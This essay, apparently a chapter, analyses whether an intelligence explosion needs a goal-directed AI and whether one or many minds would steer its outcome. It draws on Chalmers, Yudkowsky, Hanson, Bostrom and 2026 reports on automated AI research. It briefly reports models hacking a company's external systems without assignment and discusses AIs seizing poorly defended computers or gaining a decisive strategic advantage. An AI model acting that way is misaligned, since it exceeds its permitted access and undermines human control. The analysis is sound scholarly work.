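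One would expect a capable agent with the wrong goal to fail systematically, but one would expect the same of an agent with the right goal and a false belief. Systematic failure alone therefore does not reveal a hidden purpose. In either case, an observer can learn the pattern and use it to predict the next failure. If failures became more scattered as tasks got harder, knowing a system's goal would be less useful for predicting the outcomes of the hardest tasks, which presumably include reshaping the world.

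Scattered mistakes do not prove that an agent lacks a goal. A chess player in a difficult position may blunder differently every time while always trying to win. The success of a long plan depends on whether the agent notices and corrects its mistakes. If each step of a thousand-step plan has a 99 per cent chance of going right, the chance of completing it without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. But an engineer building a canal to a town can make many mistakes and still reach it by checking the water level every day and correcting the course. If a machine made scattered mistakes and did not correct them, customers, rivals and accidents would determine which of its actions had lasting effects, and would influence the result more than its goals did.

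## Does an intelligence explosion need an agent to drive it?

A machine with muddled goals could still help design a better machine, and so could a machine with no goals, if people used it as they use a calculator. If Good's feedback loop can run without a superhuman agent, evidence that an explosion is coming is not by itself evidence that a superhuman mind will make the choices afterwards.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

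The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues as follows, qualifying every step with the phrase "absent defeaters":

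1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once they have AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban on the research.

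Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An emulated brain would presumably have the wants of the person it was copied from, but the premise doesn't require an AI to want anything, because Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour.

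The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible beyond a certain point either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm, or run it for longer, even if the machine itself doesn't want anything.

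Most of the difficulty lies in the step from AI+ to AI++, where Chalmers relies on Good's idea that each machine could design a better one. This works only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

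Each system must also use its ability to create a more intelligent one. Chalmers assumes that a system will use a capacity it has if it is sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. His condition "absent defeaters" therefore includes a motive, but the motive need not belong to the machine.

| Step | Does it assume a system with aims of its own? |
|---|---|
| People create AI | No |
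| People improve the method and get AI+ | No |
| More intelligent systems are able to design better ones | No |
| Each system really does produce a successor | Yes, if it acts on its own initiative; no, if people direct the work |
| Enough of these steps add up to AI++ | No |
| The values of AI++ settle what happens next | Yes |

Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is most likely to prevent an explosion. People may decide against it, or an AI+ may see that creating a successor is not in its interests. A defender of the argument could reply that one AI+ that greatly values creating still greater AI+ is enough. This reply puts an agent at the centre of the explosion. Chalmers accepts that the reply may work if that AI+ comes first, but otherwise other AI+ systems might keep it under control.

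He also shows that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It needs only a capacity G that improves a system's ability to create systems with more G, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. G might be skill at programming, and H some kind of scientific reasoning. It is an open question whether other capacities would rise too, such as the ability to form plans and carry them out in the world. An explosion in programming skill could therefore produce superhuman programmers that are no better than people at deciding what the world should be like.

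Chalmers completes his argument for the explosion before he considers what an AI++ would do. He then makes the working assumption that it has values and makes decisions, and concedes that this may be "a sort of anthropomorphism".

### Yudkowsky on returns

Proportionality is a claim about returns, and Yudkowsky (2013) treats it as one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks what happens when a system uses its mental work to get larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more mental work. He calls the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

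His first illustration is the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's pile the average reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appear after a delay. If the neutrons released without delay had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the delay between rounds as well as the gain in each round.

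A nuclear chain reaction feeds on itself even though uranium has no aims, so a self-amplifying process doesn't need an agent. But Yudkowsky points out that if somebody inserts a rod that absorbs neutrons, the uranium doesn't push it out, whereas a rational agency would look for a way round the obstacle. It might buy computing power where it was cheapest, or steal it from poorly defended machines. This part of his account assumes aims, but they could be those of a company, because he writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups.

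Yudkowsky then describes three cases, according to how large the returns are:

- In an **intelligence fizzle**, each further gain takes exponentially more computing. Suppose an AI invests a million units of work in improving itself and gets back the natural logarithm of that, about 13.8 units. Reinvesting the 13.8 units raises the next return by roughly 0.00001.
- In an **intelligence combustion**, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. The world economy continues to do most of the work of improving AI, and no single machine contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
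- In an **intelligence explosion**, one AI rewrites its own software, acquires much more hardware, and becomes able to invent new technology before the easily available improvements run out.

His argument for the third case is that evolution did not need exponentially more time to produce each advance in our ancestors' brains. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. This argument about returns would apply to an AI that engineers were improving. Only the accompanying story, in which the AI orders custom proteins from online laboratories to build its own nanotechnology, requires a machine that is trying to become more powerful.

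Yudkowsky described the threshold in 1998 using three quantities. *Power* is the computing available to the AI, and *efficiency* is how much *intelligence* the AI gets from a given amount of power. More intelligence lets the AI optimise its own code, which raises its efficiency. If each increment of intelligence raises efficiency too little to produce another of similar size, the AI has hit a bottleneck. At the "Transcend Point", each increment produces one at least as large, or large enough to keep the reaction going. He guessed that this happens when the AI understands its own architecture, because then it can invent new abilities instead of only speeding up old ones. An earlier program, EURISKO, stalled because it could not program new domains for itself.

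Max More doubted that an AI at the human level would quickly become much more intelligent. Yudkowsky conceded that More could be right, since all humans operate at much the same level and that could mark a bottleneck for minds in general. But he thought humans were a poor guide, because people don't design their own brain circuits, whereas a self-improving AI would work on itself. His AI works on itself because he defined it that way. A team of engineers who understood its architecture equally well could make the same changes.

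### One equation for a mind, a company or an economy

A single equation covers most of these cases. Let I be the level of intelligence, on some agreed measure, and suppose that it grows at a rate that depends on its present level:

dI/dt = kI^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and r sets how strongly existing intelligence contributes to making more. If I starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, then after t years I equals (1 + t/4)² when r is 0.5, e^(t/2) when r is 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² when r is 1.5.

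| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

When r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before. When r is 1, doublings arrive every 1.4 years. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but growth could be extremely fast in the meantime. After one year the three curves are still close together, so it would be hard to tell from noisy data which one the world was following.

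The result also depends on how intelligence is measured. When r is 1, intelligence grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly. Chalmers acknowledges that an argument for an explosion on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

The variable *I* could equally be the ability of a single mind that rewrites itself, the combined ability of a company's staff, software and computers, or that of a whole economy in which firms buy better tools from one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed model with the same flexibility. In it, better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI. Output can be a country's GDP or the revenue of one AI firm, and the mathematics is the same either way. So even a proof that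 r exceeds 1 would show only that something was going to explode, not whether it could make choices.

### Services and factories

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model shows how an intelligence explosion might happen without a self-improving agent. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some develop new ones.

Improvement is recursive when the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and this doesn't require any single AI to rewrite itself. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One system turns the request into a specification, another gathers examples, and others propose designs, train them and test the results. If somebody uses the same services to build a better design service, every later project benefits, including the next attempt to improve the design service. The cycle can repeat indefinitely,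 even though each system stops when it finishes its task and none has any stake in the cycle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about research that combines AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers.

The hospital still wants its software enough to pay for it, and managers still decide that a better design service is worth having. By the earlier adaptation test, the whole arrangement might count as an agent, since it would do different work if its customers found the work useless. But the customers and managers are human, and a forecaster would learn more from studying what they will pay for than from studying any machine's goals.

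*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, identifies three feedback loops, which differ in what AI improves. Its estimates of how far each loop could go are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective computing power.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Room before physical limits |
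|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using models | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Many months to refit factories and make the chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots to mine, transport and build | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5, with energy captured on Earth |

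The software loop alone would produce a *software explosion*. Adding the chip-technology loop gives an *AI-technology explosion*, and also adding chip production gives a *full-stack explosion*. Forethought estimates that, once AI has taken over the work, the chance of acceleration is about 75 per cent for an AI-technology explosion and 90 per cent for a full-stack explosion. It calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

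Forethought's test is whether doubling the inputs to research more than doubles the output. If the inputs then grow in step with the output, this is the same as r exceeding 1. For software, Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of mental work produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow down at the low end of that range and accelerate sharply at the high end.

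The software explosion is the version most like a mind improving itself. It would probably also be the most sudden, but Forethought gives it the lowest odds. Forethought is most confident about the full-stack version because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design raises the return further. This would be an industrial boom involving mines, power stations and chip factories, with many owners. Decisions could come from all over the economy, as they do in industrial booms now, so the type that Forethought considers most likely to accelerate is also the one that least needs a single mind to direct it. Whether an explosion stays in one place is a separate question.

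### Why automated research might still need agents

Drexler's services work well when somebody can state the job in advance, but in research this is often impossible. A scientist who gets a result that makes no sense has to decide whether to repeat the experiment, check the equipment or abandon the theory. A system that does this well has to predict the likely outcome of each option and pick the best, which is enough to make it an agent. Dividing the work into small services leaves these decisions to whatever person or system connects the services, and if people do it, they slow the work down.

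As the machines get faster, human work increasingly limits the speed of the whole process. If people must do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast machines can make the process only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become the bottleneck at the AI company Anthropic. A laboratory in this position, with rivals close behind, has a strong reason to give its systems longer and vaguer assignments. "Make this program 5 per cent faster" becomes "find out why training is slow and fix it", and eventually "make the next model better". A system must set many of its own goals to carry out that last assignment.

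Bottlenecks strengthen the argument that an intelligence explosion needs an agent to drive it. Any real explosion would at times run short of chips, data, electricity or money. An undirected process may stop there, as a nuclear chain reaction does when an operator inserts the control rods, but an agent that wants the explosion to continue will look for a substitute.

Automated research may also produce agents even if it doesn't need them. Customers will pay for systems that can run a project unsupervised, so a services economy would presumably supply them. Chalmers discusses AI that answers questions and performs set tasks but "lacks goals of its own". He thinks building only such systems might be a useful first step, but that this restriction would probably not last, because sooner or later somebody will create machines with minds like ours, if only by emulating brains, and then enhance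 them.

I find no good reply to the claim that advanced research will involve agents in this sense.

But an agent with a task is very different from an agent that chooses the future. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that laboratories will have workforces of hundreds of thousands of AI systems whose only objective will be to make themselves smarter. That would be the laboratory's objective, while each system might be trying only to fix one fault or speed up one program.

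Even so, giving an agent a limited task doesn't guarantee that it will do only that task. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup, which nobody had assigned them to do. Agents with narrow aims can evidently have large effects that their developers did not choose, though this is far from an agent steering an intelligence explosion.

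### Will the easy gains run out?

An explosion may also fail to happen, with or without an agent driving it. Hanson has long objected that inventors tend to make the easy improvements first and leave the harder ones to their successors. In the 1998 exchange among Finney and colleagues, he added that faster processors don't reliably bring faster progress. Progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become far faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might have to reach a threshold of power before they affected that rate, and that they had so far been too weak. Hanson answered that even if progress depended on total computing power, the growth in computing power at the time implied a doubling about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's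 scenario.

Thorstad raises similar objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, arguing that good ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks will hold back self-improvement. There is some historical support for this, as Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

Recent AI agents seem to have the same trouble. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think AI has so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. As The Decoder reports, people had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR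 estimated, with great uncertainty, that a further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. The models started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000, but made only small contributions.

Bottlenecks can stop an explosion even when AI is very good at part of the work. Suppose that training a model takes two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process free, the cost of training halves, and then the gains end. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They also think AI may speed up the search for better algorithms without getting much better at messier work elsewhere, which is the same worry Chalmers has about G and H.

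The objection about easy gains is weaker than it looks because, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work. If the next improvement needs twice as much work as the last, but three times as many researchers are available, it arrives sooner. An explosion in AI would supply those extra researchers. Chalmers adds that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. One example can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that returns to intelligence need not shrink just above the human level.

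Better AI can also relieve some bottlenecks by earning revenue that buys more chips. But this expansion needs the cooperation of investors, electricity companies and local governments, any of whom may refuse. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such refusals are human choices, and they count as motivational defeaters in Chalmers's sense.

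### Who directs AI research in 2026?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. This is probably right, but it means most of the figures are self-reported by companies with a commercial interest in them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its system, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution without human involvement.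 In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

"Leads" is too strong a word for what the definition describes, since a person still writes the prompt and so chooses the problem. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is striking, but the step from level 4 to level 5 matters more for who drives the process. Claude had not taken that step in any area that Anthropic measured.

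The method is another reason for caution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. An outside evaluator might have scored the same records differently.

That month OpenAI also announced, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

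None of this shows how strong the feedback loop is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. For the product to exceed 1, the remaining quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

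Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Passing the test would have taken a gain of around tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point.

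The calculation is rough, and it averages over a period in which AI's contribution was growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI research could also speed up substantially before it is fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises a risk report by Anthropic for missing this possibility. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while people still chose the problems, gave the instructions and paid for the computers.

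## Would one mind make the choices, or many?

In Bostrom's track hypothesis, a single set of values shapes the whole colonised world. In the same 1998 comment, he suspected there might not be several independent, competing agents after the Singularity, though he thought economics would help to predict their behaviour if there were. A forecaster mainly needs to know what the dominant agent wants if there is one, but with a thousand agents she also needs to know how strong each is, which agreements they can keep, and what happens when they can't agree.

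### Singletons and decisive advantages

Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a world order with one decision-making authority at the top. The authority must be able to suppress threats to its position and control the main features of its territory. A world government would be a singleton, whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship, so the authority doesn't have to be a machine or even a single mind.

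In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a project that got ahead could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world. Such an advantage could produce a singleton, but either can exist without the other. The holder might not want to rule anybody, and countries could form a world government by treaty even if none of them was strong enough to conquer the rest.

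Anders Sandberg had considered a similar idea in the 1998 debate, under the name of dominant technologies. He thought the owner of one would have to meet several conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival.
- The owner can detect attempts to develop one.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

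Nuclear weapons failed this test because the United States could not enforce worldwide control over their development. Sandberg expected superintelligence to fail it too, since there would be plenty of earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes. Unlike a bomb, though, a superhuman mind could work on finding its rivals and staying ahead of them. Whether it would have time depends on how quickly they catch up.

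### Would the lead stay inside one project?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a rapid rise in capability would happen in one place. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements secret. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

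The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team had understood what computers would be good for long before almost anyone else. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

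Yudkowsky replied that world takeovers had succeeded twice before, not counting farming or industry, and that one of the two was by the human brain. He thought Engelbart failed where brains succeeded largely because of recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better mouse presumably helped Engelbart's team a little, but it didn't make its members smarter.

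Hanson found the proposed speed hardest to accept. As he understood Yudkowsky, an AI might go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, perhaps doubling its ability in an hour. Such growth would be far faster than rival teams could react. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that every project doubles its capability in the same time T, and the leader is ahead by a time L. Then the leader is more capable than its nearest rival by a factor of:

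2^(L/T)

If rivals can copy each improvement soon after the leader makes it, the copying delay replaces L. The table compares a 90-day lead when rivals can't copy the leader's improvements with a lead that copying cuts to seven days.

| Time to double | Leader's advantage, no copying | Leader's advantage, copying after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.09 times | 1.01 times |
| 90 days | 2 times | 1.06 times |
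| 30 days | 8 times | 1.18 times |
| 7 days | about 7,400 times | 2 times |

A three-month lead gives very little advantage at ordinary rates of growth. It could be decisive at very fast rates, but only if the improvements don't leak to competitors. So someone could accept Yudkowsky's view of how fast growth would be and still reject his view of the result.

Hanson thought history showed leaks becoming more important. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained much less over their neighbours. He attributed this mainly to information spreading more easily, partly because people shared more standards. Yudkowsky accepted all the factors on Hanson's list and added some that favour concentration. If competitors build their AIs very differently, an improvement to one may not work in another. Many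 projects can use the same good design, but they can't all use the same computers. An AI that took over the poorly defended machines on the Internet might then defend them against other AIs.

**Trade** also spreads the gains. When firms need each other's products, the winner's success enriches its suppliers. Trade also limits the winner's advantage, much as bottlenecks limit automated research. If UberTool still has to buy half of what it needs at the usual price, its costs can't fall by more than half. In 1998 Sandberg guessed that the smallest group that could keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. If he was right, a secretive company with fifty employees would be far too small. An AI that could run a million copies of itself might have a small nation's worth of skills in one data centre, but it would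 still lack the nation's mines and factories.

The size of the leader's advantage also depends on whether success comes from a few big decisions or many small ones. Suppose each project has an even chance of getting each design choice right, and its quality is the share it gets right. With four choices, one project in sixteen gets everything right, while the average project gets half. With 10,000 choices, about 95 per cent of projects get between 49 and 51 per cent of them right, so no project gets far ahead.

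This was one reason for a quarrel about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had built EURISKO, the program that stalled, and concluded that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible, and noted that it would make a sudden takeoff through better architecture less likely. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, and suggested replacing all its English words with random symbols to see what it could still do. Language models have since acquired their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, which partly supports both sides. Nobody had to type the knowledge in as Lenat's team did, but rival projects can train on much of the same text.

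A crowded race produces a stronger winner with a smaller lead. If two projects' abilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the better one will score 0.67 on average and the other 0.33. With nine projects, the best will average 0.9 and the runner-up 0.8. A project trying to control everyone else needs a large lead over them.

Hanson compared an AI project that aims to take over the world to total war. Yudkowsky objected that his project had not stabbed anybody, and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson answered that if new AIs can't take over easily, projects that announce a plan to take over the world could provoke serious and harmful conflict. That danger exists whichever of them was right about the speed, because rivals respond to what they believe about a project.

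Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson measured how quickly improvements would leak or how much an AI project would have to buy. Yudkowsky's case seems strongest for an AI that improves mainly by changing its own software, in secret, on computers it already has. Hanson's case becomes much stronger once the AI needs new chips or results from outside experiments.

### More, Nielsen and Chislenko

Max More had made the point about outside help in 1998. He thought that even if a much greater mind appeared suddenly, it would have to work with people, companies and machines, mostly at their speed. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He also doubted that human-level AI would quickly improve itself, partly because human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not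 found a way to raise it. So he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than ever before but no discontinuity.

In More's view, the effect of superintelligences would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed everyone else, and a lone one would make little difference. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from combining people and machines more closely, in which case it could spread widely.

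This is a good argument against a world transformed overnight, but a weaker one against a world with one chooser. Kings have always had to work through slower people, and some still decided what their countries did. A superintelligence that needs cooperation can look for people willing to give it, perhaps because it pays them well. Slow institutions might even help it, since the governments that would have to stop it are also institutions. Its dependence on people does, however, give them repeated chances to refuse.

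Michael Nielsen questioned whether a superintelligence would want to run everything, noting that Richard Feynman never ran for President. He defined a *Dominant AI* as one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant, and a *Limited AI* as one that leaves some of those areas alone. Humans and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, and a superintelligence might similarly occupy a niche that people hardly use. Nielsen called it "highly questionable" that a Dominant AI would arise within a few decades.

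In a world with a Limited AI, the superhuman AI would decide some matters and humans would decide others. But their niches overlap. Feynman didn't need the President's electricity, but a mind that cared only about mathematics might want a lot of it. Bacteria have also survived us partly because they live in places we can't easily reach.

Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, described a future in which fixed individuals matter much less. He imagined "teleological threads", chains of systems that create one another for a sequence of purposes and assemble temporary teams of small specialised units to achieve those purposes. His ideal was "a free-market Society of Mind", in which many agents with different goals coordinate without coercion. He had started the Hypereconomy project to model this. Its independent agents exchange information about how much they value things, while other agents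 coordinate them and settle who owns which knowledge.

Chislenko was partly describing what he wanted. He called for research on contracts, secure communication and systems of many agents because he feared that the world might otherwise get a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". If a market of minds needs well-designed rules to survive, a forecaster can't assume it will appear just because there are many minds.

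### Vinge's bet

Writers often treat a sudden takeoff and a single winner as one idea, but Vinge kept them apart. In the mailing-list exchange among Finney and colleagues, he ranked the possibilities on 15 September 1998, while calling it foolish to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond present methods of software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
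3. Intelligence amplification, in which people become superhuman with the help of machines, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its technology gradually become something like one superhuman organism.

Vinge said the evolution of finely distributed computer systems had impressed him a lot. His first choice was therefore a Singularity spread across many small parts that arrives in a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one.

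| | One decision-maker | Many decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Yudkowsky's local takeoff | Vinge's first choice, if the parts decide separately |
| **Gradual** | A world government formed by treaty | More's Surge, Chislenko's market |

The earlier arithmetic shows how Vinge's combination could work. If improvements reach every part of a network within minutes, no part gets far ahead of the others, even with weekly doublings. The speed of communication can therefore determine whether a takeoff is concentrated in one part of the network or spread across it.

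It is harder to say whether Metaman would be one mind or many. Vinge expected its takeoff to be very gentle, and he recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that it had already happened centuries ago. If so, a superhuman organism has existed for centuries, and most people haven't noticed it making any choices. The same doubt applies to Vinge's distributed takeoff, because a million connected parts might make up one mind, a million minds, or something that neither description fits.

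### Counting minds that copy, merge and split

In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked what happens when minds can copy and merge pieces of themselves, and when a self can grow or shrink. He returned to this on the mailing list, where he noted that processes in distributed systems start, stop and change very freely, and imagined some of them having human power or more. He foresaw "weird things being done to the notion of persistent identity".

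Suppose a program starts a hundred copies of itself in the morning and gives each a different problem. In the evening it combines the memories of sixty and deletes the rest. It is hard to say how many minds there were at noon, or which of them should keep a promise that one of the deleted copies made. A forecaster may not need to decide if all the copies were working towards the same result, because she can predict that result without counting them. But she can't ignore their number if they were competing for a place among the sixty.

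Human organisations already raise this problem. In the same exchange, Damien Sullivan applied his point about companies that dissolve and recombine to whole economies. During the Second World War, the market became a huge war machine, then mostly broke up into civilian firms afterwards. A smaller structure formed to send a few people to the Moon. So the number of important decision-makers can fall sharply under a common threat and rise again when it passes. Sullivan also saw no guarantee that minds with direct neural links would be perfectly sane and rational, since individual people make slips and seem to contradict themselves.

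Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) turn this into a general theory in *Open Ended Intelligence*. They point out that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, as an agent's ability to achieve goals, assumes there is already an agent with goals and a clear boundary between it and its surroundings. They think the more fundamental kind of intelligence is the process that produces agents, their boundaries and their goals, which they call *open-ended intelligence*.

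They argue that nobody can avoid the problem by giving an agent a "universal goal" that covers every possible goal, because pursuing some of them would prevent it from achieving others. Having a goal already means having a particular point of view, which may form gradually. When two agents meet without knowing each other's goals, those goals may take shape as they interact.

Slime moulds are one of their examples. In some species, thousands of cells live separately while there is food and gather into a single moving body when it runs out. The number of agents changes over time, and depends on how the cells have affected each other. On this view, a forecaster should try to predict how many superintelligences there will be and what goals they will have, rather than assume this at the start.

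That seems a fair criticism of some forecasts, but it doesn't show that the process will stay open-ended. Children's goals also take shape as they grow up, and many adults end up with quite stable ones. A superhuman mind might form through the process Weinbaum and Veitas describe and then pursue one fixed goal, such as making park benches, for a billion years.

*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes a future in which humans, machines and mixed organisations live by many different worldviews, whose parts their holders can replace or exchange. There is no fixed hierarchy of states, and agents form temporary coalitions around shared interests, as people do in open-source software projects. Veitas and Weinbaum claim that interactions among agents shape a society much more than the characteristics of any individual agent. If they are right, an observer could learn little about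 such a society from the goals of its cleverest mind.

Veitas and Weinbaum's world depends on abundance, because agents that no longer have to compete for resources can leave each other alone. But abundance might not be enough. Cooperation is optional in their world, so an agent that wanted all the resources, however plentiful, could refuse to cooperate. If it also had a decisive strategic advantage, the other worldviews would survive only as long as it let them.

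### Goertzel's comparison with Bostrom

In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel prefers open-ended intelligence to Bostrom's approach. He builds AI systems, and thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat every intelligent system as a reward maximiser, and so mistake the dangers of one design for the dangers of AI in general. People change their goals all the time, and their goals have only a limited influence on what they do. Goertzel's own system, OpenCog, has explicit goals, but he says these guide its behaviour without rigidly determining it.

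He also doubts that the winners of a competition among AIs would care about remaining themselves. A system willing to create any successor it can design has more designs to choose from than one that will create only successors that continue its own identity, so it should be better at producing a successor that wins. Goertzel makes the same argument about systems that insist on keeping their goals.

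The first part is persuasive, since adding a restriction can't give a designer more options. But it is weaker for goals than for identity. A system that wants park benches loses nothing it cares about if a very different machine makes them, but it loses everything if its successor wins and makes libraries instead. So A could win the competition, in the sense that its successor wins, and still have had no reason to enter it. Whether systems like A would win anyway depends on how much keeping a goal handicaps a system, which Goertzel doesn't estimate.

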